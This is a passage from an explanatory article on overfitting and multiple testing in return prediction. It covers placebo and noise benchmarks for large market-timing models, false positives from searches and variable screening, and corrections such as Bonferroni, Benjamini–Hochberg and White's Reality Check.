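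Nagel built placebo predictors that move as slowly as the real ones and are turbulent at the same times, but whose ups and downs contain almost no information about what the real economy was doing. For each predictor, Nagel estimated how strongly each month's value depends on the previous month's, and kept the surprise, the part of each value that this didn't explain. Nagel then flipped the sign of each surprise at random and rebuilt the series, so a jump in inflation might become an equally large fall in the same month.

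Trained on these predictors, the large model did almost as well as before.

| Data | t-statistic of alpha against the market | After also controlling for the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real returns and predictors | 2.42 | 0.95 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −1.84 | −0.63 |
| Predictors with signs flipped at random | 2.16 | 0.81 |

Together, the two placebo tests show that slow movement alone doesn't produce the profits, but it produces most of them when combined with the timing of volatility. The direction in which the predictors moved adds little.

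Nagel's placebo also has weaknesses. It flips each predictor separately, which breaks the correlations between them that Kelly and Malamud had kept. It also leaves the real dates of turbulent periods in the data, which Nagel acknowledges could help predict returns. Nagel reports an average over 1,000 placebo runs without showing how widely they varied, so there is no p-value for the gap between 2.42 and 2.16. Still, the test rules out fairly convincingly that the profits came from a complicated relation between the levels of the 15 predictors and returns.

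### Predictors from random dates

Guo and colleagues ran the noise benchmark described earlier on a version of the model with an intercept. The model's Sharpe ratio ranked at the 33rd percentile of 100 runs with predictors from random dates. The full results show that the real predictors contributed little.

| Measure, 1931–2020 | Real predictors | Average of 100 randomised runs | 5th to 95th percentile |
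|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.44 |
| t-statistic of alpha, controlling for the market | 2.82 | 2.88 | 2.81 to 2.97 |
| t-statistic of alpha, controlling for the market and the historical mean | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.77 to 1.95 |

The randomised runs barely differ from one another because they are nearly the same strategy. A heavy penalty shrinks the coefficients on the features but not the intercept, so each run forecasts roughly the average return of the past 12 months. The procedure chose the largest available penalty in 48% of months. Despite its 12,000 features, the fitted model was typically about as flexible as a regression with 2.5 parameters, including the intercept.

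A strategy that used the 12-month average return as its forecast had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 and an alpha t-statistic of 2.70. All 100 randomised runs had the same alpha built in, because they used the same returns in the same order. When Guo and colleagues also controlled for this strategy, to measure only what the features added, the t-statistic for the real predictors dropped from 2.82 to 0.67, which was lower than in about 97 of the 100 randomised runs.

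The randomised runs still averaged 1.33 on this last measure, when useless features might be expected to average about zero, probably for the reason Nagel identified. Blocks of predictors from the wrong dates still move slowly, so they tilt the forecast towards the latest months, and Guo and colleagues found that a momentum rule with more weight on recent returns did slightly better than the plain average. The tilt matters most for models trained on longer windows. With 120 months, the real model had a t-statistic of 1.90 after both controls, which looks close to significant, but it was only at the 74th percentile of its randomised runs.

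The benchmark can't show whether the momentum profits were luck, because every run uses the same return history. The profits were concentrated in the early decades. From 1931 to 1974, the 12-month average produced a Sharpe ratio of 0.52, against 0.46 for holding the market. From 1975 to 2020, it produced 0.35, against 0.56 for the market, and its alpha was no longer significant.

Guo and colleagues also showed that double descent happens even when the features have no predictive power. Useless features reduce a regression's out-of-sample R². When there are more features (k) than months (T), the loss for a ridgeless regression on uncorrelated features is about T/(k − T). With 12 months of data, the loss is 100% for 24 features, 11% for 120 and 0.1% for 12,000. The larger model makes smaller errors because its forecasts are closer to the historical mean, so a rising R² is not evidence that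 a bigger model has found a signal.

### The model without an intercept

The 33rd percentile applies to the version with an intercept, and Kelly and Malamud had warned that an intercept turns the model into a momentum strategy. Guo and colleagues didn't run the randomised blocks on the original version, but they examined it in other ways.

Kelly and Malamud argued for leaving out the intercept partly because the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.7%. But the model forecasts returns divided by their recent volatility, and Guo and colleagues calculated that these average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. Without an intercept, the regression can fit that average only through its features. A slow-moving feature is almost constant over 12 months, so it can serve as a substitute intercept.

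Guo and colleagues removed this substitute by subtracting each feature's average within the window. At the penalty with the best published results, the full-period Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.12, and the alpha's t-statistic fell from 3.02 to 1.15. This is strong evidence that the results came mainly from the average return.

But the historical mean explains the original version's performance less completely. Controlling for it lowered the t-statistic from 3.02 to 1.81 at that penalty, and from 2.96 to 1.88 for the ridgeless model, both slightly below the usual threshold of 1.96. The two versions' returns had correlations of only 0.50 and 0.38 with those of the historical-mean strategy, so something besides the plain average contributed, probably volatility timing. Nagel's results with flipped predictors, the closest thing to a noise benchmark for this version, support the same conclusion.

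The strategy's performance was also erratic. In *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, Coqueret and Laguerre (2026) reran it over separate 15-year periods. It averaged 7% a month in 2005–2019 and 0.5% a month in 1975–1989, compared with 4% over the full sample. The levels mean little because the size of the positions is arbitrary, but a 14-fold difference between two 15-year periods would worry any investor. The strong recent figure doesn't contradict Nagel's finding that the gains came early, because Coqueret and Laguerre measured total returns, which include whatever the strategy earned from being in a rising market, while Nagel measured alpha.

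### How much can 12 months teach a model?

Nagel also calculated the best possible performance if the theory behind large models were right, meaning that returns depend on thousands of features, each with a small effect, and the model includes all of them. From 12 monthly observations, the model can learn only 12 combinations of the coefficients. Even if someone who knew every coefficient could forecast returns perfectly, the model's monthly Sharpe ratio would be only about √(T/P), where T is the number of months and P is the number of features. With 12 months and 12,000 features, that is about 0.03, or roughly 0.1 annualized.

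With the noise level that Kelly and colleagues assumed in their theoretical examples, the figure drops to 0.017 a year. They reported information ratios of about 0.30, and Nagel concludes that learning from 12 months of data can't account for results that large.

The calculation assumes that the features are uncorrelated and the signal is spread evenly across them. The 12,000 real features all come from 15 predictors and overlap heavily, so a signal concentrated in a few common patterns would be easier to learn. In their reply, Kelly and Malamud similarly distinguish nominal complexity, which counts features, from effective complexity. However, slow-moving predictors make learning harder, because a year of data covers little of their range.

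If a model is learning a stable relation, more training data should help. The market-timing strategy did best with a 12-month training window and worse with longer ones, which is odd for a model that learns, unless the relation changes quickly. In a related study of individual stocks, Kelly, Malamud and two other colleagues got higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months than with 12. Nagel takes this as a sign that the stock-level model was capturing something real. He criticises only learning from tiny samples, and accepts that a large, properly penalised model will often beat a small one that leaves out relevant predictors.

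### Signals too weak to learn

If a real signal is too weak to learn from the available data, a model trained on real features will perform like copies trained on noise. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.017 would have an expected t-statistic of only 0.16 after 90 years. The 12,000-feature model's failure is good evidence that this pipeline found nothing in the predictors, but very weak evidence that the market is unpredictable.

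Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, try to measure the predictability that a model has missed. They use the fact that Nagel used, that the forecast is a weighted sum of past returns. Each past return contains news that won't recur, and the weights carry that news into the forecast. Let L be the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test months. If news has variance σ², the model's expected squared error must be at least σ² × (1 + L). It follows that, in large samples,

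true R² ≥ (R² + L) / (1 + L)

where R² is the model's out-of-sample score against a forecast of zero, and the true R² is the score of someone who knew the real relation. As Bryzgalova (2026), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, a discussion of the paper, puts the idea, knowing how an estimator works is enough to find out how much it overfits.

A forecast equal to the average of the past 12 returns gives each return a weight of 1/12, so L is 12 × (1/12)², or 8.3%. If returns were unpredictable, the forecast would have an R² of about −8.3%. If it scored −2% instead, something must have offset most of the expected loss, and the formula puts the true R² at 5.8% or more. A model can therefore do worse than a forecast of zero and still provide evidence of predictability.

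Chen and colleagues applied this to the same kind of data and found that models of the market's return had a negative out-of-sample R², while the true relation had an R² of at least 20%. The best machine learning models achieve a monthly R² of 1% to 2%. By Campbell and Thompson's measure, an investor who knew the true relation could raise a portfolio's average return more than 17-fold. Competition would normally eliminate such a large opportunity, but it can't when no investor has enough data to learn the pattern.

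The 20% figure depends on assumptions that don't fit stock returns well. The proof requires the news to have the same variance every month and to be independent over time, but markets have calm and turbulent periods. Nagel found that this model puts its largest weights on past returns from calm periods, so its forecasts contain less news than the formula assumes. If L is 10% but the news in the heavily weighted months has only half the usual variance, a useless model would score about −5% instead of −10%, and the formula would give a true R² of at least 4.5% when the model had no predictive power. Dividing returns by their recent volatility reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

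The bound has more support for other variables. Chen and colleagues calculated that at least 10% of the movement in the Treasury bill rate left over after a simple forecast from the previous month's rate was predictable. The best of the more flexible models they then tried reached an out-of-sample R² of 10%. No model has come close to the 20% they calculated for the stock market.

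## How many significant results does pure noise produce?

For simple searches, a short calculation gives nearly the same answer as a noise benchmark and shows why chance produces so many impressive results.

### Counting false positives

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a useless feature significant. Such a result is a false positive. If a researcher tests m useless features at significance level α, then

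expected number of false positives = m × α

and, if the tests are independent,

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − α)^m

With 20 useless features tested at the 5% level, the researcher should expect one false positive, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The last row of the table uses the number of features in Gu and colleagues' study.

| Useless features tested | Expected false positives at 5% | Chance of at least one | Expected false positives at 0.1% | Chance of at least one |
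|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 23% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 920 | 46 | almost 100% | 0.92 | 60% |

Overlap between features doesn't affect the expected number of significant results, but it changes the chance of getting at least one. If the 20 features were exact copies of one another, all 20 would be significant 5% of the time and none would be the rest of the time, which still averages to one. A group of similar features that are all significant is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of significant unrelated features.

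The formula works well when a researcher runs one regression and doesn't modify it. In a simulation on freerangestats.info (2024), a regression of a random outcome on 100 noise variables, with 1,000 observations, produced six significant variables, compared with the five the formula predicts.

Significance tests work badly when a program chooses the variables. Debertin and Freund (1975), in *The Deletion of Variables from Regression Models Based on Tests of Significance*, generated 25 observations of a random outcome and 20 columns of uniform random numbers. They ran a stepwise regression, which adds variables one at a time according to how much they improve the fit, and stopped it after seven steps, as researchers in their field often did. They counted the significant coefficients and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

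The result depended on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. With fewer degrees of freedom, a coefficient needs a higher t-statistic to be significant. Counting only the seven variables in the final equation leaves 17 degrees of freedom and a threshold of about 2.1. Counting all 20 candidates leaves four and a threshold of about 2.8.

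| Significant coefficients at the 5% level | Expected equations out of 100 | Found, counting all 20 candidates | Found, counting only the final seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 25 | 6 |
| One | 37.7 | 27 | 14 |
| Two | 18.9 | 18 | 14 |
| Three or more | 7.5 | 30 | 66 |

The average equation had about 3.2 significant coefficients when Debertin and Freund counted only the final variables, and about 1.8 when they counted every candidate, where one was expected. Stepwise selection causes this excess by favouring the variables that happen to fit best. Those variables also absorb some of the random variation in the outcome, so the remaining errors look smaller than they really are, which makes the standard errors too small and the t-statistics too large.

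Debertin and Freund recommended counting every candidate but noted that this didn't fully solve the problem. They wrote that researchers kept quiet about such searches because journals preferred equations full of significant coefficients, and a researcher who admitted to trying many variables risked rejection.

### The best of many attempts

When a pipeline reports only its best strategy, we instead need to calculate how large the best result is likely to be. Suppose the pipeline tries K independent, useless strategies and picks the one with the largest absolute t-statistic.

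1. The chance that one useless strategy has a t-statistic beyond x, in either direction, is less than 2 × e^(−x²/2).
2. Among K strategies, the expected number beyond x is therefore less than 2K × e^(−x²/2).
3. The largest t-statistic is usually near the point where this number falls to one. Solving for x gives √(2 ln 2K).

Because of the logarithm, the best result grows slowly once K is large, but it passes 2 while K is still small. The estimate is somewhat too high because step 1 overstates the chance.

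A more accurate formula appears in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which takes it from work by Bailey and López de Prado. For the highest of N independent t-statistics from useless strategies,

expected highest t ≈ (1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard bell curve stays below with probability p. In the running example, N is 20 because the pipeline looks only for high Sharpe ratios. The two z values are 1.645 and 2.09, so the expected highest t is 0.423 × 1.645 + 0.577 × 2.09 = 1.90. Dividing by √20, for 20 years of data, gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.425. The noise runs described earlier averaged about 0.42.

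When the search counts results in both directions, as in the steps above, N is 2K. Nikolopoulos simulated this search 1,000 times for each K, using 2,520 days (about ten years) of unpredictable returns, then scored each winning strategy on later data.

| Strategies tried (K) | √(2 ln 2K) | Formula with N = 2K | Average best t, simulated | Searches whose best t passes 1.96 | Average t of the winner on later data |
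|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | – | 0.81 | 5.3% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.26 | 2.77 | 2.79 | 99.9% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 3.45 | 3.48 | 100.0% | 0.80 |

All the t-statistics in the table are absolute values, which average about 0.80 for a useless strategy. On later data, the winning strategies did no better than that, however many others they had beaten.

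The first few attempts raise the average best t the most. Going from one strategy to ten adds 1.09, while going from 500 to 1,000 adds only 0.20. A researcher who can't remember whether a project involved 500 or 1,000 attempts can still roughly estimate what chance would produce, but one who makes ten attempts and counts them as one will underestimate it by much more.

The formula assumes that t-statistics follow a bell curve. If returns have more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, the best result could be higher than the formula predicts, especially when a researcher tries many strategies on a short history. Nikolopoulos tested heavier-tailed returns and found that the approximation remained accurate for the sample sizes in the study.

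A short history also raises the best Sharpe ratio that noise can be expected to produce, because each Sharpe ratio is less precise. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had 139 days of test data and recorded 545 trials. Over that period, the best of 545 independent useless strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year. None of the paper's own strategies came close to that. Further exploration brought the total to 1,620 trials, which by the same formula raises the expected best to only about 0.29 a day. This benchmark is probably too strict, because most of the trials measured forecast accuracy rather than profit, and many presumably overlapped.

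Picking the best result can also mean missing a real signal. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) points out that the strategy with the highest observed Sharpe ratio need not have the highest true one. Suppose one of the 20 settings in the running example had a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the other 19 were useless. The good setting would have the highest backtested Sharpe ratio only about 64% of the time. Otherwise, the pipeline would report a useless setting and discard the good one.

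### When attempts overlap

The settings researchers try in practice usually overlap, so they give fewer chances of a lucky result than the same number of independent settings, as with the chemists' correlated descriptors. The effective number of trials is the number of independent tests that would inflate the best result as much as the tests the researcher ran.

If the returns of any two of the 20 settings have a correlation of 0.5, half the variance of each setting's return is shared with the others. Choosing among settings can exploit only the unshared half, so the expected highest t falls from its exact value for 20 independent settings, about 1.87, to √0.5 × 1.87, or 1.32. The expected best Sharpe ratio falls from 0.42 to 0.30. About six or seven independent settings would produce the same expected values.

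Nikolopoulos estimates the effective number from the correlations between strategies:

effective number = K² / (sum of the squares of all K × K correlations)

If 500 strategies form ten groups of 50 identical copies, the sum is 10 × 50² = 25,000 and the effective number is 500²/25,000 = 10. In simulations, the best t averaged 1.90 for these strategies, the same as for ten independent strategies, and 3.26 for 500 independent strategies.

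The estimate is much less reliable when strategies resemble one another without being copies, because each strategy still has a separate chance to be lucky in the part it doesn't share with the others. In the running example, with correlations of 0.5, the estimate is 400/115, or about 3.5, roughly half the correct figure. When Nikolopoulos simulated 500 strategies with pairwise correlations of 0.6, the estimate was 2.8 effective trials, which implies an average best t of 1.34, but the actual average was 2.56.

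A single effective number of trials can't describe the whole search. With correlations of 0.5, the chance that the best of 20 useless settings reaches a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 is about 0.045, compared with 0.07 for independent settings. About 13 independent settings would give the same chance, but only six or seven would give the same average best Sharpe ratio. Extreme results overlap less than ordinary ones because a setting usually needs luck of its own to do exceptionally well. With correlations of 0.5, the example would therefore just pass the 5% threshold, but a researcher who assumed 3.5 effective trials would calculate a p-value of 0.013, which is far too low.

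*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives an upper limit on the expected highest Sharpe ratio per period among N useless strategies, however correlated they are. The limit is √(2 ln N / n), where n is the number of periods, reduced if returns in neighbouring periods are related. For 20 settings and 240 independent months, it is 0.158 a month, or 0.55 a year. The limit applies to the average over many searches, so a single search can exceed it.

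Neighbouring settings of a machine learning model usually produce similar forecasts, so the trials in a tuning search overlap a lot. Nikolopoulos compared four kinds of search on unpredictable returns, each with 400 attempts. One tuned XGBoost, a program that builds models out of decision trees, and another tuned an elastic net, a linear regression with penalties on its coefficients. The fourth column of the table shows how often a search would find a significant result if the estimated number of effective trials were right.

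| Search (400 attempts) | Estimated effective trials | Average best t | Significant if the estimate were right | Actually significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise features | 400 | 3.21 | 100% | 100% |
| XGBoost settings | 2.9 | 2.56 | 14% | 88% |
| Trend-following rules | 5.9 | 2.19 | 26% | 64% |
| Elastic net settings | 1.7 | 1.82 | 8% | 36% |

On later data, all four were significant between 5% and 7% of the time, close to the correct rate. On the data used for the search, XGBoost produced a significant result almost nine times out of ten. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in the data, and counting trials doesn't measure how much it does so.

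Trading only on extreme forecasts also makes the profits from similar forecasts less alike. Nikolopoulos simulated 1,000 sets of forecasts with correlations of 0.9. Trading on every forecast gave 1.2 effective trials and an average best t of 1.82. Trading only on forecasts above a high fixed threshold raised these to 3.3 and 2.63. Two models may agree about most days but disagree about which few are extreme enough to trade, so their profits come from different days.

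### Freedman's paradox

Researchers often narrow down a long list of features and then test the ones that remain. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how misleading this can be when the number of features is comparable to the number of observations. He generated a table of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns, then used one column as the outcome and the other 50 as features, so no feature had any real connection to the outcome.

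1. Regress the outcome on all 50 variables.
2. Keep the variables that are significant at the 25% level, a loose threshold meant only to remove the clearly useless ones.
3. Regress the same outcome on the variables that remain, and test the new regression as if it were the only one.

Freedman repeated this ten times. Alexej, in *Freedman’s paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times and reported the averages.

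| Average over 1,000 repetitions | All 50 variables | Variables that passed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F value for the whole regression | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value for the whole regression | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first regression is unremarkable, because fifty useless variables are expected to explain half of the variation among 100 observations and the F test allows for that. The screen then keeps the 12 or 13 variables, approximately, that happened to fit best, and together they still explain 31% of the variation. The second F test finds this highly significant because it compares the 31% with the 12% or 13% that the same number of useless variables would explain if chosen in advance, and does not account for the 37 or so variables that the researcher dropped.

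A researcher with 240 months of returns and 120 candidate features would have the same ratio of features to observations as this experiment. Here, a loose screen lowered the average p-value from 0.50 to 0.011, although such screens are usually defended as doing little harm because they remove only obviously useless features. Running the second regression on new data would avoid the problem.

*Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) shows a related problem with the common practice of testing individual coefficients only if the regression as a whole is significant. With a single useless feature, the two tests are the same, so the researcher reports the coefficient only when it is significant. The false positive rate among reported results is therefore 100% instead of 5%.

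Selecting variables by p-value also makes their confidence intervals unreliable. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran stepwise regressions with 40 observations and 20 useless variables, keeping those with p-values of 0.15 or less. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected variables contained the true value, zero, 41.9% of the time instead of 95%. With a selection threshold of 0.05, the figure would be 0%, because a coefficient is significant at that level only if its 95% interval excludes zero.

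### Random signals and real stock returns

Many investors combine several features, often called signals, into a single score instead of choosing one good one. An index of high-quality companies, for example, might rank them on profitability, debt and the steadiness of their earnings. In *Testing strategies based on multiple signals*, Novy-Marx (2016) tested what happens when the signals are random.

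Novy-Marx tested random signals on actual US stock returns from 1995 to 2014. At the start of each year, he gave every stock a random number for each signal. A long-short strategy for each signal favoured the stocks with high numbers. If a signal's strategy lost money over the 20 years, he reversed the signal, as a researcher would reverse a feature that predicts low returns. He then combined the best k of n signals into one score and built a strategy from it. For each choice of k and n, he built 100,000 of these combined strategies and recorded the t-statistic that only 5% of them exceeded.

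| Signals tried (n) | Signals combined (k) | t-statistic needed for 5% significance | Number of single signals that would give the same bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | almost 3.5 | 73 |
| 20 | 3 | above 4 | 1,780 |
| 40 | 4 | 5 | 98,500 |

The last column comes from Novy-Marx's theoretical model, which closely matches the results on real returns. Choosing the best three of 20 random signals is as misleading as choosing the single best of 1,780.

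Combining is worse than picking one because it lowers the risk of the backtest without lowering the average return as much. Suppose the best two signals have t-statistics of 1.9 and 1.5, and their returns are uncorrelated and equally volatile. An equal mix earns the average of their two returns, but its volatility is lower by a factor of √2, because good months for one often offset bad months for the other. Its t-statistic is (1.9 + 1.5)/√2, or 2.4, higher than that of either signal alone. For k signals, the formula is

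combined t = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_k) / √k

This is ordinary diversification, which would help if the signals predicted returns. Here the past gains were luck, so diversification improves the backtest but not future returns.

Counting the possible combinations is another way to see the bias. There are 1,140 ways to choose three signals out of 20, and each set has four distinct patterns of signs once mirror images are left out. A researcher who looks at only 20 signals and combines the three strongest, each with its best sign, has in effect picked the best of these 4,560 combinations. Because the combinations share signals, they are equivalent to only 1,780 independent attempts.

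The bias arises even when a researcher keeps every signal. If the researcher weights n useless signals equally but chooses each one's sign from its past returns, the combined t-statistic averages about 0.8 × √n. For ten signals, that average is about 2.5, which is above the usual threshold. The 5% critical value for ten signals is about 3.5, compared with 2.8 for picking the single best of the ten. The critical value rises to about 4.3 if the researcher also gives more weight to the signals that did better.

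Novy-Marx also found that, when all signals are weighted equally, dropping roughly the weaker half gives the highest backtested t-statistic. This raises the average t-statistic by almost 60% compared with using the same number of signals without selection. A combined strategy with no weak signals should therefore raise suspicion that its designer tried more signals than it uses.

If the pipeline in the running example had combined its three best settings instead of reporting one, and could reverse any that lost money, Novy-Marx's results imply that the combination would have an average t-statistic of about 3.15 even if every setting were useless. That is a Sharpe ratio of 0.70 over 20 years, higher than the 0.60 the pipeline reported. The combination would need a Sharpe ratio above 0.9 to be significant at the 5% level.

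If economic theory or earlier data fixes the signs and weights of the signals in advance, the combined t-statistic needs no adjustment for choosing them. Novy-Marx advises combining signals only when there is evidence for each one separately. A regression or neural network chooses signs and weights for all of its features, so its performance on the training data has the full bias from choosing them. Its performance on later data doesn't have this bias unless the researcher uses those data to choose between models.

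### How many significant findings are false

A 5% significance level doesn't mean that 5% of significant findings are false. It limits the share of useless ideas that pass the test, and the share of passing ideas that are useless can be far higher. That share also depends on the base rate, meaning the proportion of tested ideas that are true, and on power, the probability that a test detects a true idea. If π is the base rate, then

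share of findings that are false = α × (1 − π) / [α × (1 − π) + power × π]

The table applies this to 1,000 ideas, each tested once at the 5% level.

| Base rate | Power | True ideas detected | False positives | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 10% | 20% | 20 | 45 | 69% |
| 1% | 80% | 8 | 50 | 86% |
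| 1% | 20% | 2 | 50 | 96% |

Both levels of power are realistic in finance. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 32 years of data for 80% power and has 20% power after about five. In the weakest signal Nikolopoulos simulated, 5% of a large move repeats the next day. Even when a move of one standard deviation was enough to trigger this effect, the test detected it in only 16.2% of simulations. If one idea in ten were true and all the true ones were this weak, about 74% of significant findings would be false.

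Nobody knows what share of ideas about stock returns are true, though researchers have tried to estimate it for published predictors. The share probably falls as researchers generate features by machine, because a computer can produce thousands of candidates with no economic reason to work. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas drawn from theory, half of them true, and tests them at the 5% significance level with 80% power. About 6% of the significant findings will be false. Adding 1,000 machine-generated features, of which ten are useful, produces eight more true findings and about 50 false ones. More than half of all the significant findings are then false, even though the significance level and power of each test are the same.

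Low power also inflates the estimated size of real effects that reach significance. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 can reach a t-statistic of 1.96 in five years only if its observed ratio is at least 0.88. Among the cases that reach this threshold, the observed ratio averages about 1.1, more than twice the true value. Lukacs and colleagues found the same effect in regressions with 40 observations and one weak but real variable. The variable's true coefficient was 0.05, but its estimate averaged 0.168 when stepwise selection kept it.

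## How should significance be corrected when many models were tried?

A researcher who has the p-values from a search can correct them directly, without training any models on noise. Some corrections limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false finding. Others limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected findings that are false.

An investor about to put money into a single strategy should limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false finding, because there are no other findings to make up for a false one. White (2000) chose this stricter standard for that reason in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*. A researcher picking 200 features out of 900 for a model can accept ten useless ones, so it is enough to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. If nothing in the search works,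 the two rates are equal, because any finding is then false.

### Corrections that use only p-values

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests and a 5% level, a finding needs a p-value of 0.005 or less.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with Bonferroni's threshold of 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, the next with 5%/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It limits the same error rate as Bonferroni and never selects fewer findings.

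The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate. If a researcher selects every result with a p-value below c, m tests should produce at most about m × c false findings. If that cutoff selects i results, the false share is at most about m × c / i. To keep this share at or below 5%, the i-th smallest p-value can be at most i × 5%/m. The researcher finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then selects that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

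The Benjamini–Yekutieli method divides these thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests. The table applies all four methods to one invented list of ten p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
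| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Selected | 7 without correction | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

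Benjamini–Hochberg selects the fifth result even though 0.026 is above its threshold of 0.025, because the sixth result passes.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid however the tests are related. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and tests that tend to err in the same direction. Trading strategies can also err in opposite directions, for instance when one buys the stocks that another shorts, so the guarantee may not cover them. Benjamini–Yekutieli allows for any relationship, but only one result here is significant under it.

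A researcher can also get a weak finding past a false discovery rate test by adding strong ones to the list. If the researcher added 30 features already known to work to the ten tests above, the p-value of 0.045 would rank 37th out of 40. Its threshold would rise from 0.035 to 0.046, and it would pass.

### The running example

The best of the 20 settings had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 and a one-sided p-value of 0.00365. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this p-value by 20, which gives 0.073. The noise runs and the exact formula for independent tests both give 0.07.

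Holm gives the same answer because it uses Bonferroni's threshold for the smallest p-value. Benjamini–Hochberg does too, unless other settings also did well. For example, if the second-best setting had a p-value of 0.005 or less, Benjamini–Hochberg would select the best two settings.

Bonferroni matches the noise runs only because the settings are independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, a worthless search would reach 0.60 about 4.5% of the time, but Bonferroni would still give 7.3%. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, describe the extreme case in which all the p-values are identical. This amounts to one test, so the ordinary 5% threshold is correct, but Bonferroni and Holm still require a much smaller p-value. Both methods assume the worst possible relationship between the tests because they use only the p-values, which don't show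 how the tests are related.

### White's Reality Check

White's Reality Check uses the strategies' returns to test whether the best model found in a search beats a benchmark. It relies on the bootstrap, which resamples the real history to create artificial ones and uses them to estimate how much a result varies by chance.

1. Choose a benchmark, such as the historical mean or holding the market. For each strategy and each period, record how much better the strategy did than the benchmark.
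2. Average these differences for each strategy over the n periods. The statistic V is √n times the largest average.
3. Build an artificial history of n periods by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random from the real one. Use the same periods for every strategy.
4. Calculate each strategy's average in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. Record √n times the largest result as V*.
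5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of runs in which V* is at least as large as V.

The subtraction in step 4 removes each strategy's measured performance, leaving only chance variation. Drawing blocks preserves the dependence between neighbouring periods, and using the same periods for every strategy preserves the correlation between strategies. In the running example with correlations of 0.5, a version of this test based on t-statistics would set the threshold at about 2.64, compared with 2.81 under Bonferroni. The best strategy's t-statistic of 2.68 would therefore pass this test but fail Bonferroni.

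White applied the test to forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns, using 29 indicators of the kind commodity traders use, such as recent price changes and gaps between moving averages. White fitted a regression to each of the 3,654 possible sets of three indicators and compared the forecasts with the historical mean over 758 days from 1991 to 1994. The best regression had squared errors about 1.2% smaller than the historical mean's, which would be remarkable for daily returns.

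The best of the 3,654 regressions had a p-value of 0.107 when tested as if it were the only one tried. The Reality Check, using 500 artificial histories, raised this to 0.367. A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.107 by 3,654 and capped the result at 1. The regressions shared so many indicators that trying all 3,654 raised the p-value only as much as about four independent tests would have.

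The Reality Check takes far less computing than a noise benchmark because no model has to be refit. But it assumes each strategy either has fixed rules or forecasts from earlier data. If a model were trained on the same months used to test it, its overfitting would count as skill. A noise benchmark allows for this because the noise-trained copies overfit too.

### Poor and volatile strategies

White's test loses power when the search includes poor strategies, because step 4 treats every strategy, however poor, as if its true performance equalled the benchmark's. Suppose the pipeline in the running example had also tried 40 independent settings with Sharpe ratios around −1. These settings could hardly have produced a false winner, but the test would treat them as 40 more chances of one, raising the p-value of the best setting from 0.07 to 0.20.

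Volatile strategies cause a similar problem when V uses average returns, as it does above. If the winner earned 6% a year, a worthless strategy with a standard deviation of 30% a year would average at least that much over 20 years about 19% of the time. Including one such strategy in the search would raise the p-value to at least about 0.19.

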